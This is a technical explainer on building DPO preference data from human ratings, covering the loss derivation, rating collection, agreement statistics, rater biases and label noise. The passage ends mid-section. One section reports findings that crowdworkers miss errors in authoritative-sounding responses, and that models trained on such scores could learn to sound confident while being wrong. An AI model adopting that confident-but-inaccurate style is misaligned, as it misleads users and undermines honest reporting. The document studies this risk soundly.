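# Building DPO Preference Data from Human Ratings, and the Risks of Training on Flagged Responses

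## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is labelled "chosen" because a person or an automatic judge preferred it, and the other is labelled "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the change is measured against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to train the first widely used chat assistants. Many developers of openly released models now use DPO as a training stage.

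Organisations that run a chatbot often already have data they can use to build such pairs: thumbs up and thumbs down, scores from 1 to 5, reviewers' notes, and responses that a user, a reviewer or an automatic classifier has flagged as unacceptable. Flagged responses seem like obvious choices for the rejected response in a pair, but how well they work depends on how the DPO loss affects rejected responses. We can work out much of that effect with a little algebra.

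### Probabilities, demonstrations and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far, and builds a response one token at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Over several hundred tokens the product becomes extremely small, so practitioners use its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is about −2.41. A rise of 1 in log-probability makes a response about 2.7 times as likely.

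Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, lists the usual next stages, in order, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response. They typically include only the response's tokens in this calculation, according to *WildTrace* (2026), although the experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) included the prompt's tokens too.

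SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, and its data contain no examples of what to avoid. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in March 2022. After SFT, developers sample two responses to each prompt, ask people which is better, and train a reward model on their choices. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number per response. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy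 optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights towards higher scores.

During that last step, a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. The reward model gives accurate scores only for responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a narrow set of high-scoring answers. The procedure works, but developers have to train several models and generate text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

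### Deriving the loss

DPO optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In the notation used here, *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives *y* in response to *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the reference model.

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a rater picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

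$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The model simplifies by placing all responses to a prompt on a single scale and treating disagreement as noise, so two groups of users who want different things look like one group that answers inconsistently.

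Next comes the RLHF objective, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β (beta) sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

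This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals that distribution, so the best possible model is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(*x*) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it in practice.

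Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the implied reward. A response has a high implied reward if the trained model gives it much more probability than the reference model does. The awkward term β log Z(*x*) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it vanishes as soon as this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a probability that the chosen response *y_c* beats the rejected response *y_r*, written entirely in quantities that a developer can measure. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. For a single pair it is

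$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

The expression inside the brackets, called the margin, is beta times the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, minus beta times the change in the rejected response's. The code for the loss takes four lines in Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training.

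The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum. A real dataset covers only a small fraction of the responses a model could write, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1. Since training began, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3. The difference between these changes is 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474. The table lists this pair with some others.

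| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +10 | −20 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The weight in the last column controls how hard each pair pushes on the model. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each update, is

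$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma(-\text{margin})$$

An update therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, by an amount proportional to *w*. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin loses nearly all its influence, while a pair that it orders wrongly gains some. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The gradient in the main text of their paper is correct, but the appendix swaps the two responses inside σ. A drawback of the weighting is that if a rater clicked the wrong button, the model's sensible ordering counts as an error, and the mislabelled pair keeps a high weight for as long as the model keeps that ordering.

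In the third row of the table, both responses have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 150 and the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. The loss and the weight are exactly the same as in the row above, where the chosen response became seven times more likely, because DPO constrains only the difference between the two changes. The loss can therefore fall even as the model almost stops producing the chosen response, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

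### Choosing beta and the reference model

In theory, a smaller beta lets the model depart further from the reference model. Under the formula for the best model, if one response has a reward 1 higher than another, a beta of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds in its favour by 2.7, and a beta of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. OpenAI's cookbook *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 2 and suggests starting at about 1, although its sample job uses 0.1.

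Lowering beta does not always let the model move further from its reference, because beta also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller beta means smaller updates. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with several values of beta at a fixed learning rate. The model moved furthest from its reference at a beta of 0.002, reaching a divergence of 0.83 per token. It reached 0.54 at a beta of 0.01, as the usual account would predict, but it hardly moved at the smallest values. These betas are far below 0.1, and the main experiments used plain gradient descent, which shows the effect more clearly than the adaptive optimisers common in practice. The usual advice probably holds at ordinary settings, but a developer who lowers beta and sees little change should try a higher learning rate before concluding that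 the data is at fault.

Kruzhilov also shows that loss values from runs with different betas are not comparable. In the worked example, the difference of 5 gives a loss of 0.474 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.668 at a beta of 0.01, even though the model has changed by the same amount. Divergence from the reference model and the separate log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses are better measures of how the model has changed.

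Published betas also depend on how the code treats response length. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, gives a beta of 25 for one training run and 0.1 for another. The run with 25 used a length-normalised loss, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. For a response of 250 tokens, this gives an effective beta of 25/250, or 0.1, so the two settings are closer than they look.

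The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the checkpoint where DPO starts, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. When another model had written the responses, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data, and then ran DPO. OpenAI's guide to DPO similarly recommends SFT on some or all of the preferred responses before the preference stage.

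### What a data record contains

A preference pair needs three things: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Stripped to these parts, an example from PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, the documentation for a fine-tuning library, looks like this:

```json
{
  "prompt": "What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers?",
  "chosen": "Fix the hole.",
  "rejected": "Take them off."
}
```

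File formats for preference pairs differ in detail. The PyTorch library stores two complete conversations, one per response, and requires the same prompt in both. OpenAI's format stores the prompt once, under "input", and the two responses under "preferred_output" and "non_preferred_output". Each response must be the final assistant message.

The requirement that both responses answer the same prompt comes straight from the derivation. Z(*x*) cancels only because the two responses share *x*. With two different prompts, the difference between β log Z(*x*₁) and β log Z(*x*₂) would remain in the margin, and since nobody can compute it, the loss would leave it out and treat a difference between prompts as a difference in quality. The human judgement has the same limit. A thumbs-up on a recipe and a thumbs-down on a legal answer do not tell anyone which response is better, because no rater compared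 them. (A related method, KTO, trains on single responses labelled good or bad and needs no pairs.)

"Prompt" here means everything the model saw before it answered, including earlier turns of the conversation and any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Two logged responses to the same user question do not form a valid pair if the operator changed the system prompt between them. This difference is not visible in logs that store only the last user message.

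### Where DPO stands in late 2026

The original evidence for DPO came from models of up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written reference summaries. They reported that DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly favoured DPO in 58% of cases. DPO was also far easier to run than PPO, which contributed more to its adoption than these modest leads on small models.

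By 2024, DPO was an established step in published training recipes. Lambert and Timbers describe six rounds of training for Meta's Llama 3, each with SFT followed by DPO. None used online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from responses it writes during training. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Olmo 3 used the same order in December 2025.

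Much of the preference data in these recipes no longer comes from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage used 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the gains to high contrast between the two responses. Pairs built from user ratings rarely have such clean contrast, so results from these recipes may not hold for human data.

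Newer models often use online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training, a judge model picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO loss is used to update the weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that, for Mistral's small open models, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version, which uses a fixed dataset. The instruction-following models went through SFT and then online DPO, while the reasoning models had a reinforcement learning stage in between.

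Xu and colleagues likewise placed DPO after reinforcement learning. They used online DPO alone for their 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO alone led the 70-billion-parameter model to produce short, brittle responses, so they first ran offline DPO on a fixed dataset for that model. The preference stage raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. A fixed dataset of pairs, the kind an organisation would build from its own ratings, is therefore still useful at that scale, at least as preparation for online training.

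Some developers skip this stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to the SFT checkpoints because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. The 2026 frontier recipes that Lambert and Timbers survey rely mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning, and increasingly on training several specialist models and distilling them into one. Lambert thinks that DPO can produce a solid model, but that labs with enough engineering resources reach higher peak performance by other methods. In the same lecture, Lambert argues that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

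OpenAI has offered DPO as a hosted service through its fine-tuning platform, which it is closing in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company extended the block to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's guide gives that date as 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so a version of either model fine-tuned on the last permitted day could be used for about a week. A team starting in December 2026 will need another provider, or a model with downloadable weights and an open-source training library.

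## Collecting ratings and measuring their errors

The quality of the human judgements used for DPO depends largely on how a team collects them. The team has to decide what to ask, what scale to use, whom to ask, how many people should judge each item and what to store with each answer. Some of these choices are hard to undo. It can turn scores into a ranking later, but not the reverse, and it cannot check whether raters are consistent if nobody judged the same item twice.

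### Ratings or comparisons

When people choose the better of two responses, their choices are already in the form DPO needs. Comparisons also suit tasks where a single response is hard to grade, such as writing a poem in the style of Shakespeare. However, when both responses are bad, one is still marked as better. A rating records how good a single response was. Chatbot operators can also collect ratings during ordinary use, when each user sees only one response.

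The two formats often give different results for the same responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, sampled responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They asked people to score single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between two responses or call them equal. For 500 pairs, they compared the result implied by the scores with the direct choice. The table gives the share of pairs for each combination of score-implied result and direct choice.

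| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal. Most of the mismatch involves ties. In 27.5% of pairs the scores were equal but the comparison named a winner, and in 17.5% the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The formats named opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both named a winner. People also disagree when they use the same format, so the difference in format doesn't explain all of the mismatch. A fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

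Bansal and colleagues also found that the feedback format affects how a model scores in testing. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, random picks won 33.9% of the time, ratings-based picks 39.2% and comparison-based picks 45.1%. When people scored responses individually, the ratings-based picks had a very slight lead. A team that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

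A later dataset from NVIDIA, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), contains both kinds of judgement for the same responses. Contractors read a prompt with two responses and scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose among six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. A seventh option meant that neither response was valid. They also wrote down their reasons.

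Here the formats agreed far better, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This is less surprising given that the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, with both responses in front of them, and the researchers averaged several people's answers. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so asking for a preference directly often reveals one that the scores don't show.

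Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the best ratings-based model scored 93.0. The best comparison-based model scored 92.7 when its loss accounted for how strong each preference was. Training on ratings first and comparisons second raised the score to 93.7.

Wang and colleagues also used the comparisons to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO. This raised the model's score from 38.1 to 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges responses and the score is corrected for length. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, gave 41.0. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, every DPO version scored about three points below the starting model, although the error ranges overlap. Reinforcement learning with a reward model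 built from the same annotations scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.0 on Arena Hard, so the quality of the human judgements does not fully explain DPO's weaker results.

Asking raters to score two responses and then compare them in the same sitting adds little reading time and preserves both kinds of information. A team that can collect only one kind should ask which response raters prefer and how strong each preference is.

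### Scales and written criteria

A scale with more points lets raters express finer differences but makes the task harder. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave participants a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which they hid so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. They acknowledge that the scale adds noise to each person's ratings and makes them hard to compare between people, since one person may give a 70 to a response that another would give an 85.

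The team also needs to decide whether raters can call two responses equal. Bansal's raters chose "equal" in 31% of their comparisons. Wang and colleagues removed the option so that raters would look harder for small differences. A forced choice produces a label even when the rater has no preference, so it works best when several people judge each pair and the team can see where their answers split evenly.

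Written criteria change how people judge responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group score overall quality by whatever standards they liked, while another group first checked for listed errors such as repetition or false statements. The second group's overall scores followed those errors more closely. A team that wants accuracy to count should therefore ask raters about accuracy before asking for an overall score. Kirk and colleagues left "a good response" undefined because they wanted people's own views on contested topics.

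Raters may also interpret vague criteria differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may answer consistently, so repeating the question will not expose these differences, but asking raters for their reasons might.

### Who rates, and how many people per item

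Paid crowdworkers are quick and fairly cheap. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of responses for overall scores and £0.60 for error checks. Experts cost more, but they find factual errors that other people miss. Users know what they wanted from the chatbot, but their thumbs and emoji ratings are biased too, including toward responses that agree with them.

Having several people rate each item reduces random error. If each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. On harder items, where each rater is right 60% of the time, those figures fall to 65% and 68%. Adding raters also doesn't correct a mistake that most people share.

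A sensible compromise is to collect one or a few judgments on most items, for breadth, and many judgments on a smaller set, to measure disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has this structure. It contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

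### What to log

Each judgement should carry enough information for someone else to reconstruct what the rater saw and check the rater's reliability later. A record might look like this:

```json
{
  "context": "full conversation so far, with system prompt",
  "candidates": ["response_a", "response_b"],
  "display_order": ["response_b", "response_a"],
  "model_versions": ["assistant-2026-10", "assistant-2026-10"],
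  "judgement": "response_a is slightly better",
  "reason": "response_b gives the wrong refund period",
  "rater_id": "r-217",
  "guideline_version": "2026-09",
  "time": "2026-11-18T14:05Z",
  "repeat_of": null,
  "training_permission": true
}
```

The full context lets the team confirm that two responses answered the same input before pairing them. The model version shows whether a response came from the model the team is about to train or an older one. A pseudonymous rater ID lets the team compare a person's ratings over time without storing a name. PRISM links each rating to such an ID and to a profile the participant filled in.

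Asking raters for reasons is worth the effort when their judgements conflict. A reason can show, for instance, that one person rejected a response for its length and another for a false claim, which a label alone cannot show. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in 44% of cases.

Permission to train on the exchange needs its own field, because agreeing to rate a response does not mean agreeing to let a company train on the conversation. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent before participants began and told them to leave out names and addresses. Users of a live product may have typed private details long before they rate a response, so the team has to establish that it has permission before it exports anything.

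The "repeat_of" field marks an item that the same rater has seen before. Repeating even a small subset of items is useful, because without repeats there is no way to tell how stable the judgements are. Ghafouri and colleagues found that most widely used preference datasets lack repeats. They recommend repeating some items in later sessions, varying the wording of equivalent items and randomising the order of responses.

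### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose raters A and B each judge 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 80 | 10 |
| A: unacceptable | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 responses. But A accepts 90% of responses and B accepts 85%, so two people who accepted at those rates without reading anything would still agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters went beyond that level:

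$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low for this table because B accepted five of the ten responses that A had rejected, which is a practical problem for anyone planning to train against A's rejections.

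For scales with several steps, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On the HelpSteer2-Preference scale, "much better" and "much worse" are 6 points apart, while "slightly better" and "slightly worse" are 2 points apart, so the larger disagreement counts nine times as much.

Other statistics correct for chance agreement differently. Hosking and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which is 0.81 for the table above. Their values of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals therefore don't mean that their raters agreed more than those in studies reporting a kappa of 0.4. The difference between the two values shows that people recognise refusals more easily than false statements.

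Published kappas for general chat data are low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the ratings that HelpSteer2-Preference extends. The raw comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference reached 0.489.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing another 22% of pairs, those whose average preference rounded to zero, raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. The filtering surely removed some careless answers, but discarding dissenting votes has to raise agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong, so the final figure is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are. Teams that filter should report agreement before and after filtering.

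### Careless errors and real differences in values

A low kappa has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. A rater may have clicked the wrong button, the question may have been ambiguous, or two attentive raters may want different things. Misclicks are errors to remove, but when raters want different things, removing the minority's judgements trains the model to ignore some of its users.

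To find out which causes are common, *Diverging Preferences* examined pairs where raters disagreed about the winner, excluding those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the paper's researchers then assigned causes to 50 examples from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per example.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
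|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response was | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In 20% of the MultiPref examples, raters also disagreed about which of two refusals was better. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Still, length, format and ambiguity account for far more of the disagreement than mistakes do, so it is hard to treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer.

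Majority voting treats disagreement between raters as error. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often strongly favoured one response even when raters had split, including when the models were trained on every individual vote. DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the same concern applies. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that majority votes can under-represent some demographic groups, and it treats the choice of voting rule as much as a decision about values as a technical one.

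PRISM shows where raters' values are likely to differ. Its 1,500 participants broadly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether a chatbot should reflect their own values averaged 54 and spread across the whole scale. When raters disagree about a factual answer, it is probably worth checking the facts, but an answer about abortion probably has no single correct label.

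But PRISM also contains evidence that individual raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44. For example, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Only four looked like simple confusion about the task.

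The same researchers studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from 100 raters but only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so they are better evidence that wording can affect ratings than of how often it does.

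The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, so averaging did not cancel out their inconsistency. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the effect may come from the scale itself, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is unknown whether filtering by consistency leads to a better reward model.

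They also found that demographics, ideology and psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent, and that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Screening raters in advance is therefore not enough. When a rater contradicts their own earlier answer, the team has reason to give that judgement less weight or rewrite the question. When two raters disagree but each answers consistently, the team should first check that they read the criterion the same way and, if they did, keep both views.

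### Length, formatting and order

People often prefer longer answers, but the evidence is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Bansal and colleagues found no appreciable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, but they had capped responses at 128 tokens, which left little room for one. *Diverging Preferences* found that individuals want different lengths, so an average preference for longer answers can hide a large group that wants shorter ones.

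A team can reduce the effect of length on ratings during collection, before it resorts to filtering pairs by length. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not drive the ratings. Where long answers are necessary, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends separate labels for style and evaluations that control for length. Separate labels let a rater mark a response as "correct but too long" instead of combining both judgements in one score.

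Formatting caused a fifth to a third of the disagreements in the table above, so it influences people, but the table doesn't show in which direction.

The order of responses may also affect ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether this was because stronger models supplied more of the second responses or because people remember best what they read last. Randomising the order for every rater and logging it is an easy way to distinguish these explanations.

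### Confident tone and factual errors

Fluent, confident writing makes false statements harder to notice. In their 2023 experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The instructions to the crowdworkers told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves as an estimate of the true error rate. These are the results after they removed refusals:

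| Tone of the response | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in a fifth as many ordinary responses as the researchers did, and in less than a tenth as many authoritative ones. They thought the authoritative responses were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone and knew the purpose of the study, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large to be chance.

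Factual errors also had little influence on overall scores. In a separate part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than getting facts wrong did. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. A model trained on such scores could learn to sound confident while still getting facts wrong. Hosking and colleagues saw hints of this in Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, but it differed from the comparison model in too many other ways to show that RLHF was the cause.

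The models in the study are now old. Today's models make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining errors are probably harder for a non-expert to spot. For factual prompts, a team should use raters who know the subject, give them sources, and pay them for the time they spend checking.

### Who the raters are

Preferences learned from one population may not suit another. PRISM recruited people from 75 countries and included samples designed to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Its raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. An organisation that collects ratings from its own users faces a similar problem, since users who rate responses may differ from those who don't.

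Recruiting a broader group of raters does not solve the problem if the responses they compare are all alike. The Community Alignment researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within each country. The researchers also collected ordinary answers to the same prompts from 21 language models, whose English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

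The researchers give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular answer. If every candidate response is secular, a religious rater can only choose the one they dislike least, and the dataset records a preference for secular answers. They found that DPO and three other methods failed to learn common differences in values from PRISM. Its raters were varied, but its candidate responses were too similar.

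Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values in a single reply raised the share of response sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%. For values centred on economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase this diversity. A team should therefore check whether its candidate responses differ in ways its users care about before paying anyone to compare them.

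### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose that 80% of people would prefer response A to response B, but 20% of labels are flipped at random. A appears as the winner when someone prefers A and the label is right, or prefers B and the label is wrong. The observed share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. For a true share *p* and a flip rate ε, the general formula is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

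Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but they do not reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When a pair has many labels, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals the observed share of labels favouring the preferred response. If flips lower that share from 80% to 68%, the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the model still learns the right order but with little more than half the intended margin.

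*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate noise rates of 20% to 40% in real preference data. It also cites one in which a 10% increase in noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. The noise-rate estimates include ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. If most disagreement reflects taste and ambiguity, as in the *Diverging Preferences* sample, the share of labels that are plainly wrong must be lower.

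A team can estimate its own flip rate from items that two people judged. If each person errs independently at rate ε and every item has one right answer, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 20%. Real differences in taste also lower agreement and make the estimate too high, so the method works best on items with a clear answer.

### Losses that allow for noise

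Two modified losses try to account for flipped labels. Write *m* for the DPO margin and ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*) for the ordinary loss. The label-smoothed version, also called conservative DPO, mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a version that subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

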